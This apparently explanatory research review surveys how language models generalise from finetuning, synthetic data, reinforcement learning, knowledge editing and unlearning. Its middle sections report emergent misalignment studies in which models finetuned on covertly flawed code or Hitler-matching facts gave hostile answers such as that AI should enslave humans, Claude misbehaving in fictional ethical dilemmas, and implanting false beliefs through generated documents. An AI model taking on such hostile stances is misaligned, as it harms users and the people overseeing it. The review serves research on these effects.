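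The model still makes an inference when it chooses the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, as a statistician does with the coin, because no finetuning document contains that choice. But relying on concepts the model already has limits what finetuning can reveal. The model should do well when it has a suitable concept and badly when it doesn't, or when a more familiar concept fits almost as well. The confusion of Ankara with Istanbul fits this pattern, as does the finding that GPT-3.5 could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

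The function x + 883 shows that a model's available concepts need not be a fixed list. A model that can represent addition and the number 883 can represent their combination, even if that combination was rare or absent in its training data. Familiarity also doesn't explain why x − 1 succeeded and x + 5 failed. To test whether models can do more than select an existing concept, researchers would need a hidden rule that the original model can't represent even with an explanation in the prompt. If the model could still describe the rule correctly after finetuning on examples, finetuning must have done more than push it towards a concept it already had.

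### From behaviour to a name

Abduction is inferring the explanation that best accounts for an observation. Someone who knows that sprinklers wet lawns and sees a wet lawn on a dry day may infer that a sprinkler was on. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether models can do this with explanations learned in training. They borrowed two fictitious chatbots from Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), Pangolin, which answers in German, and Albatross, which gives wrong yes-or-no answers. They added one of their own, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, without any examples of the chatbots' behaviour.

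They then gave each model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% when it saw no replies. The German replies therefore raised the odds from about 1 to 1 to about 5 to 1, a smaller effect than the 84% alone suggests. The results for Albatross and Axolotl gave no support for abduction, and GPT-4o became less likely to say "Axolotl" after seeing Axolotl's behaviour. GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

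In a second experiment, the researchers finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with more and more words beginning with vowels. The model previously trained on the chatbots' descriptions reached an average of 50% after four rounds, while a model without that training took seven. Imran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the first model had inferred it was meant to be Axolotl. However, its tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked in the second round and then mostly declined, before its use of words beginning with vowels rose sharply. Training on descriptions of such replies might make them easier to learn, whether or not the model connects them with a name. The comparison model had no preliminary finetuning, so a better control would be a model finetuned on descriptions of other chatbots.

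### What a model concludes from bad code

Finetuning a model on narrow data can change its behaviour well outside that data's subject. In 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

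One control experiment suggests that the model had drawn a conclusion about what sort of assistant would write such code. Training on the same flawed code did not make the model hostile when the requests explained that the code was for a class on computer security. If the model had only learned to write bad code, the stated purpose should have made little difference. Secretly supplying flawed code is evidence of malice, but a teacher's request for it provides an innocent explanation.

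Later that year, Betley, Cocola and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the one with City 50337. They finetuned a model on 90 harmless facts about an unnamed person's life and tastes, such as a liking for Wagner. All the facts were true of Adolf Hitler, but none identified him on its own. The model took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. Evans lists these experiments under inductive out-of-context reasoning. They also fit the idea of selection well, because the facts pointed to a person whose views the model had already learned from its original training data.

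Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied why the effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. The model's activations on a test question before narrow finetuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards, so much of this variation seems to come from the original model. Finetuning also shifted the activations on training and test questions in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap. The overlap would be complete if finetuning added the same vector everywhere, so a constant vector is at best an approximation.

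### When training changes little beyond the examples

Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar result with documents about AI. Midtraining takes place after a model has learned to predict general text and before it learns to act as an assistant. Models midtrained on documents about misaligned AI became less aligned in situations that resembled the documents. This effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. It never appeared in more realistic tests of the models as chatbots and agents, where models trained on documents about aligned AI and misaligned AI scored about the same. OpenAI presents these as early negative results and expects that other kinds of midtraining may generalise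 better.

The choice of training examples can affect how far a model generalizes from them. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. According to a review of research from May and June, this makes the test less informative, because a good score no longer indicates good behaviour elsewhere. Training the model to advise other people on ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

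### What might decide how far a lesson spreads

Training can find a broad change more easily than a narrow one. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, showed that a model can learn to give harmful advice in one field without becoming harmful in general, but only when an extra penalty discouraged changes in other fields. The general solution fitted the training data better and held up better when the researchers perturbed it. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules and found none that clearly kept the model better aligned while fitting the narrow data equally well. This inductive bias resembles the preference for small weights that leads a model to complete a table of facts. If the model already represents malice as a single direction, moving along it may be simpler than learning to be malicious only about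 code.

The same reasoning would explain why models often learn so little from good examples. A model that already behaves well in most situations can fit a few more examples of good behaviour by correcting its response to one kind of scenario, without learning a new general concept. Flawed code offered without warning is much harder to reconcile with a helpful assistant, so the simplest way to fit it may be to change what kind of assistant the model is. None of the experiments above tested this explanation directly.

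The number of weights being trained may also matter. Gemma identified functions when Wang and colleagues finetuned one suitable layer, but not when they finetuned all of them. With more weights to adjust, the model could presumably learn the outputs without connecting them to a concept. In the risk task, though, finetuning all the layers worked about as well as finetuning the best one, so training more weights doesn't always keep the model from making that connection.

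Researchers also judge the two kinds of result by different standards. They would consider the effect alarmingly broad if training on code made 20% of a model's answers hostile, but developers would say that alignment training had failed to generalise if it improved only 20% of a model's behaviour in new situations. This may explain part of the contrast between emergent misalignment and weak alignment training. A fair comparison would measure how widely good and bad behaviour generalise in the same model, on the same questions.

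## Can extra computation turn existing data into new knowledge?

In the experiments so far, networks drew conclusions as a by-product of ordinary training or when somebody asked a question. Developers can also use extra computation to draw conclusions in a separate step, by having a model write out what its data imply, taking a vote among many imperfect sources, or searching for answers that a checking program accepts. Processing can't add information about the world, so any such information in the results must come from the original data or from something the developers added, such as a stronger model or an answer key. People can easily overlook these additions and credit the computation with the whole gain.

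### Training on written-out consequences

Because of the reversal curse, a model finetuned on the sentence "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" usually can't name Karen Lawrence's child, although it would have no trouble if the sentence were in its prompt. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, used the second ability to make up for the lack of the first:

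1. The model reads a statement and writes others that follow from it or contradict it.
2. It estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
3. A program labels every statement true or false, choosing the most probable set of labels that is logically consistent.
4. The researchers finetune the model on the statements labelled true.

Suppose the model starts from its own claim that whales are fish and derives that whales have gills. It gives the claim a probability of 0.6 and the consequence a probability of 0.2. The score for accepting both statements is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the score for rejecting both is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Accepting only the claim would score 0.48, but that is inconsistent because the claim implies the consequence, so the program rejects both. If the claim comes from a trusted source, the researchers fix its label as true and discard whatever conflicts with it.

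After finetuning only on facts about celebrities' parents, Llama-2-7B answered 2.2% of the reversed questions correctly. When the training data also included the written-out consequences of those facts, it answered 48.3% correctly, though its accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. The added text contained no new facts about the families. The model could already restate a sentence it was reading, and training on the restatements made their content available from the weights.

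The method also raised the model's accuracy at judging facts from 71.7% to 83.5% when it started only from the model's own claims. But finetuning on the claims the model rated as probably true, without adding any consequences, gave 80.0%. Repeated runs differed by several points, so the consequences may have contributed little here.

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) generated new text from whole documents. Their method, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write passages about how pairs and triples of them relate to each other in that document. From 265 articles and short books containing 1.3 million tokens, GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens.

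Training on this text raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, when it answered without access to them. Training on the original documents made the model worse, and training on paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph. The original model scored 60.4% when it could look up passages, so EntiGraph's gain was 80% as large as the gain from lookup.

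GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so its prior knowledge of them can't explain the whole result. But GPT-4 Turbo had access to the documents as it wrote, and its ability to interpret them came from outside the documents. Yang and colleagues had not yet shown that a model could do this for itself.

### How the gains grow with more synthetic text

To explain EntiGraph's results, Yang and colleagues use a simple model in which a network memorises every link it is trained on and infers nothing. Generating each synthetic passage involves picking two entities at random and searching for a chain of known links from the first to the second. If a chain exists, the passage links the first entity to every other entity in it.

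On the railway, a passage about A and F links A to all the other towns, while a passage about A and C adds only the link from A to C. There are 30 ordered pairs of towns. Four of them (A with C, D, E or F) produce the link from A to C, but only one produces the link from A to F. If k pairs produce a link, the chance that that link is still missing after t passages is (1 − k/30)^t.

| Link | Pairs that produce it | Present after 10 passages | After 30 | After 100 |
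|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 4 | 76% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| A to D | 3 | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| A to E | 2 | 50% | 87% | nearly 100% |
| A to F | 1 | 29% | 64% | 97% |

Adding up such curves for all the links gives the general formula,

accuracy(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the share of links that the documents state, and C is the share that chains can supply. A fraction μ(k) of the links that chains can supply have a chance a_k of appearing in each passage. Accuracy rises quickly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and finally levels off. In a network of 100 entities with an average of three outgoing links each, the documents state about 3% of the possible links, and chains connect about 88% of the pairs, but no amount of synthetic text can supply links between the remaining pairs.

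The formula closely fits EntiGraph's results. But at 455 million tokens, accuracy was still rising with the logarithm of the token count, so the experiment never reached the predicted plateau. A sum of many exponential curves is also flexible enough to fit most smooth growth.

### Missing reasoning and invented worlds

Authors leave out many of the steps that led to what they wrote. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini fill in the missing background and reasoning between passages of mathematical web text. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter language model on the expanded text. The model solved 25.4% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset, compared with 5.7% after training on the same amount of raw text and 19.4% after training on step-by-step paraphrases.

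Some of that gain could have come from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge of mathematics, so in a second experiment the small model wrote the missing steps itself after a little initial supervision. It produced several candidates for each passage, and the method favoured those that best accounted for the text that followed. The human-written text therefore served as a rough check on the model's guesses. The model then trained on the result and repeated the process, improving over at least three rounds.

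Synthetic text can also teach a skill without teaching any facts. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) used programs to generate small worlds of invented people and questions about them, such as who is the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend. They trained models on 10,000 questions at a time, rewarding correct answers. After training, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored 56% to 131% higher than before on questions about the real world.

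The prompts contained all the necessary facts in both training and testing, so the model had become better at connecting facts it was given. The generating programs supplied the rules of family relationships and a correct answer to every question. Finetuning on written solutions from the same worlds improved performance only within those worlds, and training on real questions still worked better than training on invented ones.

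### Three players and a vote

The chess models that Zhang and colleagues trained on games by weaker players show how much a vote can add. Suppose three players each choose between two moves and each err one time in five, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err or if all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104.

The majority is therefore wrong about one time in ten, while a model that copies a player at random is wrong one time in five. In the chess models, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Choosing the most probable move rather than sampling raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, where sampling would sometimes have produced a blunder.

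Voting doesn't help if the players make the same mistakes. If all three err in the same positions, the majority still errs one time in five. If each player errs independently three times in five, voting raises the error rate from 0.6 to 0.648. Zhang and colleagues suggest that shared mistakes explain why their third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. The moves in the third set of games were less varied, which fits this explanation.

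A model can sometimes overcome shared misconceptions if people write mostly about what they know. Abreu and colleagues simulated specialists who each had only 1% or 10% of the facts right. With enough specialists who rarely wrote outside their subjects, a model trained on their writings answered almost every question correctly. It did worse on questions that needed one fact from each of two specialists, answering 34% correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered more than 60% of these questions correctly.

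When a model chooses chess moves by voting, the developer supplies only the voting rule and no new information about chess. Zhang and colleagues note that removing errors this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

### What search adds to a network

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, far surpassed human players without learning from any human games, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) showed in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. For each position, a network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. Before each move, a search uses these estimates to explore several hundred continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict both the search's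 choices and the winner. The improved network then guides the next search.

Like deductive closure training, this loop works out an answer slowly and then trains a network to give it quickly. But AlphaZero has a more reliable check, because the rules of chess determine who has won, whatever the network estimated. Everything AlphaZero learned about good play follows from about a page of rules, worked out with an enormous amount of computation. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the leading chess engine, it won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

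Results from its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, separate the contribution of the weights from that of search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) that the full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network playing without search. A 400-point lead in Elo means odds of ten to one, so the formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Training had stored a great deal in the weights, but much of the program's strength still depended on search during the game.

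### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen them?

Developers train language models in a related way, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. Researchers disagree about whether this teaches models anything new.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves each problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 90% therefore raises pass@1 from 1% to 90%, but pass@256 only from 92% to almost 100%.

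They found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Its successes don't seem to be lucky guesses, because the researchers read its reasoning on 25 very hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had made solutions the model could already produce more probable, but had lost some rare ones. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, extended what a model could solve.

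Part of the reason lies in how the training works. A common method, GRPO, scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from it. (In self-play somebody usually wins, so AlphaZero rarely has this difficulty.) They therefore finetuned each model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method is useful, but the solutions came from an outside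 teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' conclusion quite well.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, present a stronger challenge. They trained a transformer on a made-up grammar in which certain strings contract to single letters. The model then had to reduce a long string to one letter and was rewarded only for ending on the right one. The hardest problems needed more steps than it could write within its 256-token limit.

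At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts because it had learned shortcuts. For example, if ae contracts to c, and bc contracts to a, then bae contracts to a, and the model began to write this as a single step. The grammar already entailed this shortcut, and training stored it in the model. Finetuning only on successful attempts worked less well, since an attempt can reach the right letter despite an invalid step. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, which discourages steps that occur mostly in them.

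With a higher length limit, the original model might have solved the same problems one step at a time, so this result is less dramatic than it sounds. The shortcuts let it do more within a fixed amount of computation, much as networks learned rule 54's recurring patterns when they had to predict it directly. The shortcuts also depended on earlier training that included runs of consecutive contractions. The same proportion of contractions was not enough when they were more isolated.

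Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, used similar shortcuts when it had to simplify logic circuits. It solved 57 of 160 circuits that were too long to simplify one gate at a time. In 7 of 9 test circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that training had never required.

Results from other experiments differ on how far such learning goes. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025), models trained on a number puzzle could solve larger puzzles, using solutions with unfamiliar shapes. But in *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most cases when mathematics problems required a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had already practised on chains of two subproblems learned to solve chains of three to five through reinforcement learning, but without that practice it didn't improve at all.

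Some of this disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable subtasks can build solutions that the original model lacked. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time. Training has only improved skills the model already had, but the model now solves a problem it would almost never have solved before.

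### A proof that no training text contained

In November 2026, search with a checker settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines.

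The proof follows from axioms that mathematicians have known for generations. A short program could try every possible Lean proof in order and print the first one that proves the hypothesis, so at least one proof has very low Kolmogorov complexity. But the program would take far too long to be useful, and until November no text contained the proof for a model to memorise.

The weights did contain a great deal of other mathematics, which presumably guided the search, as AlphaZero's network does in chess. Dividing the credit is harder here than in Go, where researchers could turn off the search. Alpöge also contributed. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Lean could reject any step that didn't follow, but it supplied no ideas. Developers can now use the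 finished proof to train later models.

### Training on unchecked output

Training models on their own output, without checking it or adding fresh data, can make them worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) finetuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text produced by the previous one. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

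Rare material tends to disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a fact, a sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of leaving it out. The next model can't learn the fact from that sample, and later generations can't recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues discarded most or all of the original text at each generation, and the damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that developers would normally add synthetic data to their existing data. Their experiments with language and image models showed that adding data in this way largely prevents collapse.

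We can see why by estimating an average. Suppose the first estimate comes from n real measurements with variance σ², so its expected squared error is σ²/n. Each later generation draws n artificial measurements around the previous estimate. If these replace the old data, every generation adds another σ²/n, and after 100 generations the error is 100 times as large. If they join the old data instead, the new batch makes up only 1/i of the total at generation i, so it adds only σ²/(n·i²). The total error then stays below

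(σ²/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = (π²/6)(σ²/n),

or about 1.64 times the original error, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for linear regression. Keeping the real data limits the damage, but the error never falls below its starting value, because the artificial measurements contain nothing about the true average that the real ones did not.

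## Which experiments can tell stored consequences from shortcuts and from on-demand inference?

A network that has learned only which towns are neighbours may correctly answer that C and F are three stops apart. It could have stored that distance during training, or stepped from C to F when asked. It could also have copied the answer from a sentence in its training text, or used a shortcut, such as guessing a large number because F has only one neighbour. All four methods give the same answer, so researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes.

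| What researchers do | Stored consequence | On-demand inference | Copied from the corpus | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a premise | Old answer stays | New answer | Old answer stays | Depends on whether the cue changed |
| Remove a premise | Answer survives | Answer disappears | Answer survives | Answer survives if the cue does |
| Replace the intermediate entity inside the network | No effect | Answer follows the replacement | No effect | No effect |
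| Use invented facts whose consequences appear nowhere | Works | Works | Fails | Works if the cue is there |
| Keep the facts but remove the cue | Works | Works | Works | Fails |

Only invented facts separate a stored consequence from a copied answer, so researchers have to rule out copying before the other tests mean much.

A map also complicates the prediction about changed premises. If a network stores positions, learning that C is now next to E may move C's embedding and so change its distance to every other town. The network could then give some updated answers without chaining any facts.

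### Changing a premise

Researchers have used this test to find out whether people store long-run predictions. In one experiment, 58 people watched sequences of three images that ended in rewards, and learned which of two starting images led to the larger reward. The researchers then swapped the final rewards in some games. In others they swapped the links, so that each middle image led to the other sequence's ending. Either change made the other starting image the better choice, but participants saw only the later part of each changed sequence before they had to choose between the starting images.

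Someone who works through the links when choosing should adjust equally well to changed rewards and changed links, while someone who has stored only how good each starting image is should adjust to neither. Someone using a successor representation should adjust better to changed rewards, because the stored visit counts still work when the rewards change but become outdated when the links change.

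The participants revised their preferences after both changes, but more after the rewards were swapped, and they took longer to answer when the links had changed. This suggests that people combine stored predictions with some inference on demand. Forgetting or confusion can't easily explain the difference, because both changes have the same effect on the right answer and the participants learned both about equally fast.

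### What edited language models do

Researchers usually change a premise in a language model by editing its weights. Knowledge editing aims to change one fact, such as the team a footballer plays for, and leave unrelated facts alone. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, tests edited models on questions that take two, three or four steps. Accuracy falls as the number of steps rises, according to a summary in *RIPPLECOT* (2024).

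*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of consequences. For example, if an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answer about the professions of Prince's siblings. The researchers counted only edits that the model could recall and questions for which it had known the relevant facts before the edit. On questions that used the edited fact as a first step, GPT-2 got between 17% and 38% right, depending on which of three editing methods was used.

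If models stored consequences, most failures after an edit should be old answers. Cohen and colleagues checked 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, a method that changes a small part of one layer. Only 20% to 27% were old answers. In 31% to 45%, the model gave no real answer, producing text such as "unknown", and the rest were new wrong answers. The edits had mostly disturbed what the models knew, which fits none of the four accounts.

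The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method beat ROME by an average of 29 percentage points. If the model had stored the old consequences, they were not strong enough to override the prompt. However, a model may process a fact in its prompt differently from one in its weights, so this result is weak evidence of how it uses stored facts.

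In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) studied the damage that editing causes in a small network whose structure they knew. They arranged 2,048 invented entities in three different circular orders and trained a two-layer transformer on relations such as "two places clockwise". The network correctly answered 94% to 99% of questions about relations that it had to infer from others, and its activations formed rings.

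The researchers then used ROME to replace a correct answer with another entity on the same ring. When the new answer was one place from the old one, accuracy on a second ring, which the method was supposed to protect, fell by 2 percentage points. When it was two places away, accuracy fell by 67 points, and at three or four places by about 75. To measure the distortion, they compared the distances between all pairs of representations before and after the edit:

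R = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖.

Here D is the table of distances and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Among edits meant to correct the network's mistakes, R accounted for about 90% of the variation in lost accuracy. In similar edits to the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, larger shifts distorted the ring of months more and lowered the model's score on a general reasoning test.

These results suggest that the facts share a structure, since editing one damages so many others. But the results can't show whether the network had stored particular consequences. The edits also contradicted the other relations in the ring, which still placed each entity in its original position, so no set of updated answers would have been consistent.

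### Why a failed update proves little

Suppose a model is edited to say that Lena Hart is now a citizen of Japan, but it still names her old country's head of state when asked who her country's head of state is. The model may have stored the old answer. Or the edit may have changed only its replies to direct questions about her citizenship, so the model still uses the old country when it infers other facts from her citizenship.

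The second explanation seems to account for many failures. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) finetuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on changed facts. The models recalled the new facts 97% to 100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that used them as a first step. Before finetuning, they had correctly answered 51% to 54% of the corresponding questions. In a quarter to a half of the errors, they gave the intermediate entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state, which a stored old answer can't explain.

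Shi also looked at Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the point in the question where the model should have worked out the new entity. In layer 24 of 28, these were closer to the new entity than to the old one in only 38% of questions, up from 23% before the edit, so the later layers were still getting the old entity in most cases.

To fix this, Shi added a term to the training penalty:

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖².

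Here h is the model's internal state after reading a phrase like "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart", and e is its original state after reading "Japan". Training on this penalty included no two-hop questions, but accuracy on them rose to between 62% and 71%. The models could not have stored these answers before the edit, because the premises were new. The method makes the first step easier by teaching the model directly that the phrase stands for Japan, but the model still has to retrieve Japan's head of state when asked.

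An edit can also put a fact in a layer that is too late for the first step of a question or too early for the second. For example, in tests reported in *SUIT* (2025), AlphaEdit, which writes facts into early layers, got 48% of questions right when the edited fact was the first step and none when it was the second. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) addresses the problem by writing copies of each fact into many layers, from the 5th to the 20th.

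Finetuning has the opposite pattern. Shi found that ordinary finetuning on new facts gave 81% to 89% accuracy when the edited fact came last. This doesn't establish that the model makes an on-demand inference, using facts stored in late layers for the second step, because the right answer is the same word that finetuning has just trained the model to produce. *PropMEND* (2025) warns that models can get some of these questions right by copying from the edited fact, without making any inference.

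Some edits also change a model's answers about a fact's consequences. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes usually bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. The researchers then asked the model about things the fact should affect, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. Edits made with AlphaEdit mostly failed these tests. They also finetuned the model on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 generated documents in which the fact was true. This usually changed the model's answers, though it worked less well for facts that contradicted basic science.

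Training on generated documents looks like a good way to change a premise, but the model may copy its consequences from the documents instead of inferring them. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a long description of a world in which the fact is true, and the description included some of its implications. A stricter test would remove every document that mentions the consequence being tested. Even after a successful edit, whether the model uses the new premise can depend on the question. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

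### Removing a fact

Unlearning methods try to make a model forget particular facts, for instance to protect privacy. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked whether a forgotten fact can still be deduced from facts the model recalls. Suppose a model no longer recalls that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If it still recalls that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone who extracts these two facts can use the researchers' rules to deduce the forgotten one.

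The researchers built a set of 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for deriving one relationship from another. A model has deeply unlearned a fact if the rules can't derive it from the facts that remain. There are usually several ways to do this, and in the example, forgetting either of the two supporting facts is enough. They tested four unlearning methods on four language models. The methods could remove the target fact itself, but they either left enough facts to deduce it or also removed more than 20% of the unrelated facts.

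Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, extended the idea to facts from the Harry Potter books and to newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. Their method searches for chains of known facts that support the target, then finds the set of facts that breaks every chain with the lowest total model confidence. For example, we can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings because they have the same father, Arthur, or because they have the same mother, Molly. If the model's confidence is 0.9 and 0.6 in the two facts about Arthur, and 0.8 and 0.7 in the two about Molly, the method selects the fact it is less confident in from each pair, for a total of 1.3. Wang and colleagues report that the target is easy to reconstruct if it is the only fact removed.

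But these experiments mainly test whether the premises survive, because neither requires the unlearned model to draw the conclusion itself. Wu and colleagues use rules to make the deduction, and the Harry Potter experiment uses a separate language model to judge whether the remaining facts support the target.

Removing a premise and then asking about the conclusion would better distinguish stored consequences from on-demand inference. If a network loses the fact that C is next to D but still answers that C and F are three stops apart, it must have the distance from somewhere else. If that answer disappears while unrelated answers survive, it probably depended on the premise. Researchers would also have to check that the network had learned the premise before they removed it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) points out that many evaluations assume this, which can make unlearning look more successful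 than it is.

### Intervening inside the network

Researchers can avoid some problems with editing by changing a network's activations while it answers a question. If the model works out Lena Hart's country before it looks up the head of state, replacing that country with another in the activations should change the answer. If it retrieves the head of state directly from her name, the replacement should not change the answer.

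Shi tried this on finetuned models that recalled their new facts but often failed to use them. Replacing the activations for the intermediate entity with the original model's activations for the correct one raised accuracy from 21–28% to about 55% in Qwen2.5-7B, and to 35–51% in the other two models. Activations for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so disturbing the activations was not enough to produce the improvement.

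The reverse intervention also worked in models trained with the extra penalty, where putting the old entity back reduced accuracy from a little over 50% to between 12% and 31%. This is some of the most direct evidence for on-demand inference in language models, because only the intermediate entity changes while the question and the weights stay the same. It doesn't rule out stored answers to some questions, since many answers were wrong even with the correct entity in place.

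Freezing the embeddings stopped transformers from learning to find the right arm of a star. This shows that training needed adjustable embeddings, but because freezing changes what a network can learn, it doesn't show how a finished network uses them. To test that, researchers would have to move an embedding after training. If positions are stored along one direction, moving D past E in that direction should change every answer that depends on their order, while moving D the same distance in random directions should not.

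### What a probe can supply by itself

To make that change, researchers first have to find the right direction, usually with a probe. Comparing the probe with one trained on random labels shows whether it is flexible enough to fit arbitrary labels. But it doesn't show whether the network encodes a consequence or only the facts from which the probe works it out.

We can build such a list by hand. We give each of the six towns a random label of length 1, with all the labels perpendicular to each other. Each town's embedding is the sum of its own label and its neighbours' labels, so the embedding of C is b + c + d and the embedding of E is d + e + f. These share only d, so their dot product is 1. Neighbouring towns have a dot product of 2, and towns three or more stops apart have a dot product of 0.

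We built these embeddings by hand, without any training, and they contain only the five facts. Yet if we plot the towns using the two strongest patterns in the embeddings (the first two singular vectors), they form an arc in the right order from A to F. A probe or a person looking at the plot could pick up this order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise caution that pictures of embeddings can reveal a geometry but can't establish how far it extends, and they recommend also checking the dot products. In our embeddings, the dot products are the same for towns three stops apart as for towns five stops apart.

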